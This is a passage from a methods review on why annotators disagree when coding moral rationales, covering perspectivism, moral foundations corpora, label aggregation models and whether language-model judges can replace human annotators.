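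"Weak" perspectivism means collecting many labels and then reducing them to one, while "strong" perspectivism keeps all the labels when training or testing a model. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026), a study of political images, adds a view of truth to each. Weak perspectivism assumes that a correct answer exists and some annotators come closer to it, while strong perspectivism assumes that several valid answers coexist and that what is correct depends on the group.

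The case for reporting how annotators' codes for a moral rationale were distributed does not depend on the claim that no correct code exists. Even if there is a correct code, readers can see from a 3–2 split how uncertain the winning code is.

The case for keeping disagreement as data has limits. An annotator who mixes up two definitions in the codebook has made a mistake, whatever their moral outlook. Basile and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem, and Sirotkina warns that researchers who adopt strong perspectivism may mistake noise for perspective in factual tasks.

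A rationale can also lack a single correct code because its wording fits several ethical theories. Even annotators with the same moral views could code "help her because she is in need" differently.

### Moral foundations on Twitter, Reddit and Weibo

Much of the evidence comes from texts coded with moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed. In its original form, the theory sorts moral intuitions into five foundations:

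- *care*, about kindness and avoiding harm;
- *fairness*, about justice and equal treatment;
- *loyalty*, about standing by one's group;
- *authority*, about respect for leaders and traditions;
- *purity*, about avoiding physical or spiritual contamination.

Each moral foundation has a virtue and a vice, such as care and harm. A foundation code does not identify the writer's ethical theory, since "Cutting the power would kill patients" expresses care whether the writer is a utilitarian or a deontologist. Agreement on foundations is therefore only indirect evidence about agreement on ethical styles.

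The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, from 2020, contains about 35,000 tweets, each labeled by at least three of 23 trained annotators. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) followed with 16,123 comments and split fairness into equality and proportionality. Its 27 undergraduate annotators had two months of lectures, discussions and practice. Early on, they discussed their disagreements and sometimes changed their labels.

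Trager and colleagues, citing the Twitter corpus paper, warned that focusing on maximum agreement can inflate agreement figures and suppress natural variation. They asked annotators to be consistent but not to adopt stereotypes that would raise agreement at the expense of their own beliefs. Yet they chose the five annotators who did most of the annotation partly for their agreement with others, so the finished corpus probably contains less disagreement than the original 27 annotators would have produced.

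Most of the kappas for Reddit were low, while the prevalence-adjusted version, PABAK, was medium to high. The purity code helps explain the gap, because a majority vote assigned it to only 323 comments, or 2%. If two annotators each assigned it to 2% of comments at random, PABAK would still be 0.92, so a high value is weak evidence that annotators recognise purity in the same comments.

In *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus*, Cao, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe how three annotators labelled 25,671 Chinese posts and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. The corpus includes only the most significant labels for each post. Kappa ranged from 0.45 for posts on people's livelihoods to 0.92 for posts on animal protection. Cao and colleagues do not say whether they calculated kappa before or after the discussions, so these values may overstate how similarly the annotators first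 read the posts.

### The 23 Twitter annotators, reanalysed

In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) reexamined the individual annotators' labels for the Twitter corpus. Krippendorff's alpha was low to moderate for all five foundations, and noticeably lower for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness. Ren and colleagues link this to earlier findings that people across the political spectrum endorse care and fairness, while the other three have narrower support. But authority, loyalty and purity were also the rarest codes, which may have lowered their alphas.

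The annotators often worked on different tweets, each labeling about a seventh of the corpus on average. When Ren and colleagues linked every pair of annotators who had at least 500 tweets in common, the network formed separate clusters. Some annotators had no tweets in common, so their readings can't be compared directly.

Ren and colleagues instead tested whether knowing who the annotator was helped predict the label. They used three versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018. The text-only version used no information about the annotator. The tendency version added three numbers per annotator, showing how readily that person chose the virtue, the vice or neither. The individual version gave each annotator a separate set of weights for interpreting the text. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100.

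| Foundation | Share of labels marking it | Text only | Tendency | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 20.4% | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 |
| Fairness | 19.2% | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 |
| Authority | 14.4% | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 |
| Loyalty | 13.6% | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 |
| Purity | 9.3% | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 |
| Average | – | 62.6 | 66.8 | 72.8 |

An average gain of 10.2 points is strong evidence that the annotators differed consistently, since a model could not predict random mistakes on new tweets. It is weaker evidence that they differed in their moral views. When Ren and colleagues replaced the learned tendencies with a count of how often each annotator had used each label, the predictions were about as good. Much of the gain from using learned tendencies could therefore come from some annotators applying labels more readily than others.

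The individual version improved on this, so ticking habits do not fully explain the disagreement. Some of its gain may reflect the topics each annotator was given, but Ren and colleagues also compared four annotators who had seen similar tweets. Two of them tended to find neither care nor fairness. The other two had similar tendencies on care but opposite tendencies on fairness, which a general readiness to tick boxes cannot explain. They might differ in their moral values or in how they understand the word "fairness". The researchers had no access to the annotators' politics or moral values, so they could not test either explanation.

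When Ren and colleagues averaged the individual version's predictions for all 23 annotators to get one label per tweet, the results matched the aggregated labels much less closely than the text-only version's predictions did. They take this as a warning that good scores on aggregated labels can hide variation between people. They also acknowledge a simpler cause, that the average includes guesses about how annotators would label tweets unlike any they had seen.

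### Five votes, five results

Suppose five annotators code the wedding rationale that recommends telling the bride discreetly. Three choose care, one chooses virtue because the text appeals to honesty, and one chooses utilitarianism because it says that marrying into a lie would harm her. Only three of the ten pairs of annotators agree. The result depends on the method:

| Method | Result | The two lone votes |
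|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Care | Disappear |
| Any-vote label | Care, virtue and utilitarianism | Count as much as the three care votes |
| Soft label | Care 0.6, virtue 0.2, utilitarianism 0.2 | Keep their share |
| Annotator-specific model | A predicted code for each annotator | Survive if they fit that annotator's habits |
| Dawid and Skene's model | A probability that each code is the true one | Count as probable errors, or outweigh the majority |

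*Any-vote labels* accept a code if at least one annotator chose it. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this rule for the Twitter and Reddit corpora in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*. The rule keeps minority readings but greatly increases the number of codes assigned. It labels 22.3% of tweets with purity, although only 9.3% of the individual labels in Ren and colleagues' data mark it. The rule also keeps mistakes. If each annotator wrongly ticks purity 5% of the time, a tweet with three annotators has a 14% chance of a false purity label, and one with eight annotators has a 34% chance.

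*Soft labels* give each code its share of the votes. A model trained on them learns to predict the whole distribution, usually by minimising

loss = −Σ s(c) × log q(c)

where s(c) is code c's share of the votes and q(c) is the probability the model gives it. For the wedding rationale, predicting 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 gives a loss of 0.95, while a more confident 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 gives 1.26. If the target were the majority label alone, the confident prediction would have the lower loss, 0.11 against 0.51.

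Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, tested this approach with the language model RoBERTa, comparing one model trained on soft labels with a group of five trained on majority labels. With soft labels, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement rose from 0.29 to 0.41 on Reddit comments, but only from 0.51 to 0.54 on tweets. Soft labels did not reliably help the annotators whom the models represented worst. F1 for those annotators barely changed on tweets and fell from 0.67 to 0.62 on Reddit comments.

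A soft label also describes only the people who voted. With five annotators, the 95% Wilson interval for a 60% share runs from 23% to 88%. Basile and colleagues recommend at least 12 annotators for a two-way choice, so that a majority can be statistically significant. But adding annotators does not help if they all resemble one another. Trager and colleagues' annotators were students at one private university, and their politics and moral values leaned liberal.

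*Annotator-specific models* predict the label each annotator would choose, as Ren and colleagues' tendency and individual versions do. Suppose a model using only the text gives care, virtue and utilitarianism probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but the annotator who chose virtue often does so. Adding 1.5 to that annotator's score for virtue multiplies its weight by about 4.5. The probabilities become 0.35, 0.53 and 0.12, and the model predicts virtue. If the annotator chose virtue only this once, the model has no such tendency to learn and will predict care.

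*Dawid and Skene's model*, from 1979, assumes that every item has one true code and that annotators sometimes miss it. For each annotator j, it estimates π_j(k, v), the probability that this person enters code v when the true code is k. If p(k) is the overall frequency of code k, the probability that k is the true code, given everyone's votes, is proportional to

p(k) × Π π_j(k, v_j)

where v_j is annotator j's vote and the product runs over all annotators. Because nobody knows the true codes or the error rates in advance, the method estimates them in turn. It can start from the majority labels, use them to estimate each annotator's errors, use those errors to update the codes, and repeat until the estimates settle.

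For the wedding rationale, suppose only three codes are possible, all are equally common, and every annotator is right 80% of the time, with errors split evenly between the other two codes. The probability of getting the annotators' codes is 0.8³ × 0.1², or 0.00512, if the true code is care, and 0.1³ × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.00008, for each of the other two. The probability that care is the true code is therefore 97%.

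The model can also favor the minority label. Suppose the three annotators who chose care each also choose it for 60% of true virtue rationales, while the one who chose virtue labels 90% of those correctly and mislabels only 5% of other rationales as virtue. With everything else unchanged, virtue now has a probability of 88%. This improves on majority voting if the lone annotator is the better reader. But if the four people simply disagree about morality, the model still has to record somebody's view as an error.

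The method also relies on annotators coding the same items. Ren and colleagues could not estimate annotators' ability and tweets' difficulty on a common scale because the Twitter data contained disconnected clusters. A study of model rationales could avoid this problem by having every annotator code a shared sample.

### How much of the disagreement is predictable

Majority labels fit some annotators much better than others. Falk and Lapesa compared each person's labels with the majority's and found F1 scores from 0.49 to 0.75 on Twitter and from 0.62 to 0.83 on Reddit. In a third dataset, where annotators marked the human values behind arguments, the scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.99.

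Features of the text, such as length, emotional language and irony, explained about 18% of the variation in disagreement on Twitter, 10% on Reddit and 3% for the arguments. The remainder includes careless mistakes, ambiguities that these features did not capture, and different interpretations of the codebook, as well as differences in the annotators' moral views.

In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) tried to predict disagreement in the same collection of arguments, using eight values and four annotators. One argument was that a multi-party system would bring fresh ideas. One annotator saw an appeal to universalism, perhaps because such a system gives everyone an equal chance, while another saw achievement and personal security.

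A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to predict directly whether the annotators would disagree reached an F1 of 0.80. BERT and Llama models that predicted each annotator's labels, which were then compared for differences, scored between 0.25 and 0.36, below the 0.51 from random guessing. The comparison is not entirely even, because only the direct method used balanced training data. Still, it shows that a model of individual annotators can be poor at predicting where they differ. If it misses a rare value for all four annotators, it will predict agreement even when one of them marked that value.

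Predicting disagreement directly could help researchers choose which rationales to have more annotators code. It would not show why annotators disagree, because Homayounirad and colleagues count any difference between annotators as subjectivity, even one caused by a single person's mistake.

### Reading a moral theory and judging right from wrong

The perspectivist argument is most persuasive when annotators judge what is right or wrong. When they code a rationale, they have to identify the theory it expresses, which they can do without deciding whether that theory is correct. A utilitarian, for example, can recognise an appeal to duty. An annotator's own morality should therefore matter less here than in a moral judgment.

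Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025), in *That is Unacceptable*, asked the same people both to interpret comments and to judge them. Their 57 annotators, who were students, activists and researchers, read YouTube comments about controversies involving six celebrities. They marked whether each comment's writer was attacking the celebrity, defending them or neutral, and then rated how unacceptable the comment was. Alpha was 0.501 for stance and 0.222 for acceptability. The two questions had different answer scales, so the gap is only approximate, but its direction is what one would expect if interpreting a comment depends less on personal values than judging it does.

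The annotators also completed a questionnaire on moral foundations, and the researchers sorted them into two clusters by their answers. The 16 people in the smaller cluster put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity than the other 41 did. Overall, the two clusters judged the comments very similarly, marking 38% and 37% of them as attacks and giving the same average rating for unacceptability.

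The clusters differed more on particular celebrities. The smaller cluster marked 21% of the comments about J.K. Rowling as attacks, compared with 13% for the larger one. For Andrew Tate, the smaller cluster marked 61% of the comments as defences, compared with 71% for the larger one. If these differences are real, annotators' moral views can affect even how they read a writer's intention.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Each annotator read only 35 of about 350 comments per celebrity, so the two clusters may not have read the same mix of comments. The statistical tests compared labels rather than people, even though labels from the same person are likely to resemble one another. With a 5% significance threshold, the dozens of tests across moral clusters, genders and occupations would also produce a few false positives.

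In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 people only to identify which of 19 basic values social media posts expressed, and found large individual differences in their answers. Everyone who read one post about invisible disabilities agreed that it expressed concern for equality and did not express tradition. They disagreed about whether it expressed humility, with some seeing the post as a reminder not to assume too much about other people.

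Agreement was low across the dataset. Epstein and colleagues then fine-tuned a language model and adapted its predictions to each person, using a few of that person's answers. The adapted predictions had a rank correlation with people's own answers that was 66% higher than that of other people's answers and 28% higher than that of the consensus. People therefore have stable and partly predictable ways of reading values in a text.

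Those ways of reading may not come from people's own values, though. Someone may mark humility often because they define it broadly, and a codebook with a precise definition could remove that difference. The procedure may also have magnified small differences in how readily people marked values. Participants saw the specific values in a broad group only if they had first marked that group, so leaving out a group ruled out every value in it.

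When annotators code explanations by ethical theory, their own morals are most likely to matter when they are forced to choose the strongest reason. The invented bridge rationale, for example, appeals to a duty to protect people and also includes the claim that fifty lives outweigh five. A deontologist might take the duty as the main reason, while a utilitarian might choose the numbers and treat the duty as incidental. Each would be ranking the reasons by their own sense of what counts as a good one. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

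A direct test would measure annotators' own ethical views and then have all of them code the same rationales, first listing every reason and then choosing a dominant style. If utilitarians and deontologists list the same reasons but choose different dominant styles, their moral views probably affect how they rank the reasons rather than which ones they identify. If their lists differ, the influence begins when they identify the reasons. If neither differs, perspectivists would need another explanation for the disagreement. Trager and colleagues collected moral questionnaires from their annotators, but five people are too few for such a comparison. The test would need dozens of annotators with a wide range of views, and the researchers would have to keep every individual code.

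## Where disagreement between annotators comes from

Suppose one annotator codes the guard's sentence "I cannot turn my own sister away" as care ethics and another codes it as deontology. A strict coder would suspect that the codebook lacks a rule. A supporter of multiple codes would think that both labels fit and that the annotators had no way to record both. A perspectivist would wonder whether the annotators disagree about what relatives owe each other. The mismatch would look the same under all three explanations, so an agreement coefficient can't distinguish between them.

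### Five sources of mismatches

*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), which presents a way to measure agreement when items can have several labels, lists common causes of low agreement. They include guidelines that are incomplete, ambiguous or open to different interpretations, lapses of concentration, and real differences in how people interpret the material. For moral rationales, five sources are worth separating:

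- *Ambiguous text.* The guard's sentence does not explain why a sister's claim matters.
- *Overlapping codes.* Two codes cover the same reason, as pragmatism and utilitarianism both cover minimising harm.
- *Different readings.* One annotator reads loyalty to a friend as virtue, another reads it as care, and both would give the same answer again next month.
- *Lapses of attention.* A tired annotator misses the sentence about duty.
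- *Forced choice.* Two annotators find the same two codes apt but have to pick one, and they pick different ones.

Ambiguous text and overlapping codes are easy to confuse as sources of disagreement. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls a task ambiguous if there is too little context to infer what a speaker meant, and vague if a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. A longer explanation from the model could resolve the ambiguity in the guard's sentence, but it would not help annotators choose between two codes that share a definition.

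Careless labels are hard to spot because they look just like unusual readings. *VariErr NLI* (2024) tried to separate the two. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They explained their labels, and later judged whether their own and each other's labels were valid. The number of items with more than one label fell after the annotators reviewed their own labels, and fell further after they reviewed each other's. Some variation remained, but errors had accounted for a good deal of the apparent difference of opinion.

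The drop after self-review is stronger evidence of error than rejection by colleagues, because annotators were rejecting their own labels. Colleagues who reject a label may have caught a mistake or outvoted a legitimate reading.

### From a reading to a label

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, model how an annotator's reading becomes a single label. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, sets out the full model, which has four steps:

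1. Each annotator has a *stable response set*, which contains the codes they would consistently endorse if they did the task carefully. The list θ* gives the share of annotators who have each possible set.
2. The annotator may overlook a code or add a wrong one. The *error matrix* E gives the probability of reporting each set, given the stable set.
3. The annotator must then pick one code. The *forced-choice matrix* F gives the probability of picking each code, given the reported set.
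4. The researcher sees only the *observed label*. The list O gives the share of annotators who choose each code.

Together, these steps give

O = F(Eθ*)

The model makes two independence assumptions. The first is that annotators with the same stable set for the same rationale have the same probability of making any given error. The second is that annotators who report the same set for the same rationale have the same probability of picking any given code from it, even if their stable sets differed.

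Ethical coding could easily violate the assumption about how annotators pick codes, because they may favour the code closest to their own moral views. For a fixed group of annotators, the formula still holds if F contains the group's average probabilities. The assumption matters when a researcher estimates F from one group and applies it to another, or uses F to predict how often two particular people will agree.

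### The same readings with a different majority

Suppose a rationale appeals to both a duty and a good outcome, and 60% of annotators find both deontology and utilitarianism apt, 25% find only deontology apt and 15% find only utilitarianism apt. Assume for now that nobody makes an error.

If the annotators who see both codes choose deontology 80% of the time, deontology's share of the labels is

0.25 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.73

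If they choose it 20% of the time, the share is

0.25 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.37

The majority label changes from deontology to utilitarianism only because the annotators break ties differently, since each of them reads the rationale as before. A line in the instructions, the order of the codes on the screen, or a habit from training might change how they break ties.

Random lapses distort the results much less. Suppose one in ten of the annotators who would endorse both codes if they were careful overlooks one of them, and is equally likely to miss either. The reported sets are then 54% both, 28% only deontology and 18% only utilitarianism. Deontology's share becomes 71% instead of 73% in one case, and 39% instead of 37% in the other. Both shares move slightly towards 50%, and the majority label stays the same.

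A researcher can't tell from the labels alone which situation they are in. A 73% share for deontology could also come from a group in which 73% find only deontology apt, 27% find only utilitarianism apt, and nobody finds both apt. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without errors, the labels determine the response sets only if the task is *fully specified*, meaning that every possible response set has its own option. With two ethical codes, adding a "both" option would achieve this. Seven codes give 127 possible response sets, which is too many to list as separate options, so annotators would have to tick every code that applies.

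The example also shows how much of the disagreement comes from having to choose. With the 80% tie-break, two randomly chosen annotators give different labels 39.4% of the time:

| The two response sets | Share of all pairs | Pairs with different labels, as a share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Are identical | 44.5% | 11.5% |
| Share one code but are not identical | 48.0% | 20.4% |
| Have no code in common | 7.5% | 7.5% |
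| Total | 100% | 39.4% |

Only about a fifth of the mismatches come from annotators with incompatible readings. The rest come from pairs who could have agreed on a label that both found reasonable.

A shared tie-break can instead produce agreement. If everyone who sees both codes chooses deontology, the same readings give matching labels for 74.5% of pairs, compared with 50.5% if they choose at random. The effect can be larger across many rationales. Suppose two annotators code 100 rationales that all mention both duty and consequences, half of them mentioning duty first, and both annotators find both codes apt every time. If they choose at random, they will match on about 50, for a kappa of about 0. If they always code the first reason, they will match on all 100, for a kappa of 1, even though they understood the texts equally well in both cases.

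### What tie-breaks do to the choice of a judge model

Guerdan and colleagues developed the model to study a problem with how researchers choose judge models. Researchers usually compare each candidate's labels with human labels and choose the one that agrees best. If the human labels come from a forced choice, this may simply be the candidate that breaks ties most like the annotators.

The final version of the paper tested nine commercial language models on 11 labelling tasks. Choosing a judge model by the standard forced-choice method led to performance up to 31% worse than choosing one by response sets. (The first version, which used five models on a toxicity task, reported 34%.)

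A revision from August 2025 lists eight judge models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, Mistral Large, Mistral Small, DeepSeek Chat and Llama 3.3 70B. The tasks included judging whether a comment was toxic, whether a summary was fluent and whether one sentence followed from another. Each model answered every item ten times with a forced-choice prompt and ten times with a prompt that asked for all reasonable options. The researchers then measured how well each model would decide which texts to filter out and how well it would estimate the share of texts with some property. Estimating that share resembles calculating one code's share in a moral profile.

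The models resolved ties very differently. Guerdan and colleagues estimated how often each model, having chosen the negative option, would also have accepted the positive one as reasonable. On the fluency task, the estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent, but GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one forced-choice measure, a version of Kullback-Leibler divergence. Choosing a model by that measure would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

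The method that worked best averaged the squared differences between the probability that humans would include each option in a response set and the probability that the model would. It needs response sets from annotators, but a small sample can be enough. The researchers got nearly the same results by collecting at most 200 pairs of answers, each a forced choice and a response set, and using them to convert the remaining forced choices.

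In the ethical example with the 80% tie-break, such a sample would show that about 66% of the annotators who chose deontology also found utilitarianism apt, and that about 44% of those who chose utilitarianism also found deontology apt. Applying those rates to the labels recovers the original share of annotators who saw both:

0.73 × 0.66 + 0.27 × 0.44 = 0.60

This conversion assumes that the rates are the same for every rationale. They might not be, since an annotator who labels a text about a promise as deontological is less likely to have seen a utilitarian reason in it than one who gives the same label to a text about the bridge dilemma. A study of moral rationales would benefit from sampling paired answers from every dilemma.

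Guerdan and colleagues partly simulated the human half of the experiments because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. They constructed the human response sets using the range of tie-breaks they had seen in the models. The results show how much harm it can do when people and models break ties differently, but not how large that difference usually is. None of the tasks involved ethical theories.

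### Agreement depends on the question

The same people can agree closely or hardly at all about the same texts, depending on what they are asked. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) had three annotators judge 100 everyday dilemmas. In one, a teacher sees a friend and colleague bullying students and must either stay silent or report it. The annotators chose the better action after reading only the dilemma, then chose again after reading a possible bad consequence of each option. They also marked which option would benefit the person described, in this case the friend, regardless of whether it was morally right.

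| Question | Fleiss' kappa | Percent agreement between pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Which option benefits the person described? | 0.92 | 94–98% |
| Is the person described as good, bad or neutral? | 0.71 | 83–89% |
| Which action is preferable, after reading the consequences? | 0.36 | 66–69% |
| Which action is preferable, from the dilemma alone? | 0.32 | 65–68% |

The questions about who benefits and which action is preferable each had two options, and chance agreement is about 50% for both. The gap between 0.92 and 0.32 therefore can't come from the number of options or from one answer being much more common. General carelessness is also unlikely to explain it, because careless annotators would have made mistakes about who benefits too. The annotators could see that silence would help the bullying teacher, but in many dilemmas they disagreed about what someone ought to do.

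Reading the consequences hardly changed agreement, which suggests that missing information about outcomes was not the main cause of disagreement. This comparison is less secure because, with 100 dilemmas, a difference of 0.04 could easily be chance. The consequences were also in the same spreadsheet row as the dilemma, so annotators had to avoid looking at them when first answering.

Disagreement about the dominant style probably has two sources, since annotators have to recognise the reasons in a text and judge which one matters most. If they nearly always agree on which reasons are present but not on which one dominates, more training in recognising utilitarian reasoning would do little to reduce disagreement.

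### A study that could separate the sources

One study could test all five sources. For example, 12 annotators might code the same 200 rationales, with six randomly assigned to an ordinary codebook and six to one with sharper boundaries between similar codes. On separate days, each annotator would enter a response set for every rationale and choose a single dominant style. Half of each group would choose the dominant style first, since listing two codes could affect which one an annotator later picks. Three months later, everyone would recode 50 of the rationales both ways without seeing their earlier answers.

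To test for ambiguity, the researchers could also add a sentence to some rationales. For example, the guard might say, "I cannot turn my own sister away, because she is frightened and needs me." If annotators using the same codebook then agree on care ethics, the ambiguity of the original text caused their disagreement.

| Source | What to compare | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous text | The original rationale and the version with an added reason | Agreement rises when the reason is clear |
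| Overlapping codes | The same rationales under the two codebooks | Sharper definitions remove mismatches between similar codes |
| Different readings | Response sets from different annotators on both occasions | Annotators differ from one another but repeat their own sets |
| Lapses of attention | Each annotator's response sets on the two occasions | Annotators change their own sets with no clear pattern |
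| Forced choice | Response sets and single labels | The sets overlap but the labels differ |

Repeat coding should collect response sets as well as single labels. An annotator who finds deontology and utilitarianism equally apt, and has an independent 80% chance of choosing deontology each time, will contradict their earlier label 32% of the time. This would look like carelessness, even though the annotator's response sets would be identical on both occasions. An annotator who always chose deontology out of habit would never contradict themselves, and would look more reliable without having read the text any better.

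Annotators in other fields do not always give the same labels when they repeat a task. For *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators repeated some of their judgments five months later. Their new scores had a rank correlation of 0.788 with their old ones, significantly higher than the correlation between different annotators. Some of the disagreement between two annotators therefore comes from each annotator's own inconsistency.

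Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, reports a case closer to coding explanations. An expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels for its role in the chain of events. Months later, the same reader divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently in all three myths. The two sets of labels followed much the same sequence but started one step apart. One reader and three myths are not much evidence, and ethical codes have no such sequence. Still, annotators might reliably find where each reason in a rationale begins and ends but be unsure what to call it, and a study that recorded only the final label would miss this.

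### Dividing up the variance

*Variance components* show how much of the variation in the answers comes from each part of a design. For a single code such as care ethics, let y be 1 if an annotator includes it in a response set and 0 if not. A simple model is

y = average + rationale + annotator + (rationale × annotator) + remainder

Suppose the researchers fit this model to the repeated response sets under one codebook, and get these invented results:

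| Component | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | 0.10 | Some texts express care more clearly than others |
| Annotator | 0.02 | Some annotators enter care more readily than others |
| Rationale × annotator | 0.08 | An annotator reads a particular text in their own way, and does so again |
| Remainder | 0.05 | An annotator's answer changes between occasions |

A study of moral profiles is meant to measure the variance due to the rationales. This variance is 0.10 of the total of 0.25, so two different annotators' answers would correlate at about 0.40. Krippendorff's alpha for a yes-or-no code would be roughly the same. The same annotator's answers on two occasions would correlate at 0.80, because the annotator's general habits and particular readings stay the same.

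Repeat coding separates the last two components into 0.08 for stable readings and 0.05 for inconsistency. Without it, they would appear as a single quantity of 0.13, and the data would be consistent with both a strict coder's view that it is all noise and a perspectivist's view that it is all perspective. Refitting the model for the sharper codebook would show which component shrinks when the definitions improve.

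*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies a more detailed version of this approach to human labelling. It separates the effects of item difficulty, lasting differences between annotators, and relations between particular annotators. In its case study, certain pairs of annotators consistently agreed or consistently diverged, which random mistakes would not produce. The paper concludes that the disagreement was mostly systematic and that several consistent interpretations coexisted. This is good evidence against treating all disagreement as noise, but as with the readings of humility in social media posts, the cause could be different definitions rather than different outlooks.

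### What each view predicts

Strict coders should expect the sharper codebook to remove most of the rationale × annotator component, because they think annotators differ mainly when the rules leave room for it. If the component stays large after careful training, better rules alone are not enough to remove the disagreement.

Supporters of multiple codes should expect most mismatched labels to come from annotators whose response sets share at least one code. In the example with the 80% tie-break, about four-fifths of the mismatched labels did. The supporters would be wrong if annotators who disagree on the dominant style usually have no codes in common.

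Perspectivists should expect annotators to enter different response sets from one another even with the sharper codebook, and each annotator to enter the same ones again three months later. Those differences would also have to correlate with the annotators' own moral views to show that morality is involved.

Strict coders and supporters of multiple codes would both predict a rise in agreement on the dominant style, say from 60% to 90%, after a new tie-break rule. Deciding between them would therefore require comparing annotators' response sets from before and after the rule. If annotators list the same codes as before, the rule has changed only which one they enter. If their sets have become more alike, the rule has also changed how they read the rationales.

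## Whether language models can replace human annotators

The study that would separate the sources of disagreement requires 6,000 codings from its 12 annotators. A judge model could save them that work, but whether it can safely replace them depends on how it compares with them. Agreement between several judge models is a poor substitute for that comparison.

### What judge models offer

Language models can code far more responses than human annotators can. Samway and colleagues' judge model coded 425,600 responses. An annotator who spent one minute on each would need about 7,000 hours, or three and a half years of full-time work. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, write that models are fast and cheap, don't get tired, and sometimes do better than crowd workers. A judge model can also apply the same codebook to the first rationale and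 the last, while a person's coding habits may drift over several weeks.

*Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) tested how well leading models of the time identified moral foundations, using more than 250,000 human annotations of over 100,000 texts. The models were about as good as the best annotators in balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to finding a foundation where it is present and leaving it out where it is absent. They missed fewer foundations than people did but had slightly more false positives.

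Even a few false positives can distort a moral profile if the code is rare. Suppose 2% of rationales express purity, and a judge model labels all of them correctly but also adds the purity code to 3% of the others. The measured purity share will be 4.9%, more than double the true share.

Consistency also depends on the wording of the codebook. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used GPT-OSS-120B to judge whether moral analyses met criteria written by philosophers and by other models. When two criteria made the same moral point about the same analysis, the judge model was less likely to mark the philosopher's version as met. A team that rewords its codebook after validating a judge model should therefore validate the model again.

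### Similar verdicts for different reasons

In August 2026, Machidon and colleagues compared five people and seven language models on 500 short scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments. Three of the five people judged each scenario. The paper classes Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 as frontier models. The other four were open models, Gemma 12B and 27B and GaMS 12B and 27B. The GaMS models are Slovene-centred relatives of Gemma.

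Pairs of people agreed on verdicts 88.1% of the time (Fleiss' kappa 0.755), compared with 91.2% for pairs of frontier models (kappa 0.815). Each frontier model also matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of items, so by this measure the models look like excellent substitutes for human annotators.

Participants also chose reasons from fixed lists for three of the five kinds of scenario. In the commonsense cases, those who judged an action wrong ticked one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises. The table gives Jaccard overlap for the principles and percent agreement for the questions that allowed only one answer.

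| Reasons | Between people | Between frontier models | Between open models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense cases | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.566 | 0.350 |
| Principles, deontology cases | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.297 | 0.235 |
| Status of the excuse, deontology cases | 63.2% | 76.7% | 52.2% | 53.7% |
| Ground for the verdict, justice cases | 72.7% | 76.0% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

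The frontier models agreed closely with one another, but not with people. In the commonsense cases, a model and a person agreed less than two people did, so the models' agreement with one another does not show that they were better annotators.

To judge whether a model could replace one human annotator, the figures to compare are 0.420 for humans and 0.350 for models. The gap is fairly small, with the model figure about five-sixths of the human one. The 0.350 combines frontier and open models, so the best model may do better.

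Each deontology case pairs a reminder about a duty with an excuse for not doing it. In one, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver replies, "No because I stole this car." All three people rejected the excuse, and two of them classed it as irrelevant to the duty. All the models rejected it as morally wrong. Across the deontology cases, people chose "irrelevant" most often, at 37.9%, while frontier and open models both favored "morally wrong", at 57.0% and 55.8%.

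Machidon and colleagues conclude that the models respond to the wrongdoing in a scenario and fail to track how the excuse relates to the duty. This fits another of their examples, in which someone won't walk the dog today because they walked it yesterday. People called that excuse irrelevant, but several models called it morally wrong, even though the story contains no crime to respond to.

Another possible explanation for the toll-booth case is that the question about the excuse's status was a forced choice. "I stole this car" is both irrelevant to the toll and an admission of wrongdoing. People and models may treat both answers as correct but choose differently between them, as Guerdan and colleagues found that models do on other tasks. Letting them select every answer that applies would show whether the models also classify the excuse as irrelevant.

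This evidence is indirect for judge models because the participants gave reasons for their own verdicts, whereas an annotator reads someone else's reasons. A model that would never cite promise-keeping itself might still recognise it in a text. The five people also shared a broadly Central European background, so a more varied group might have overlapped less.

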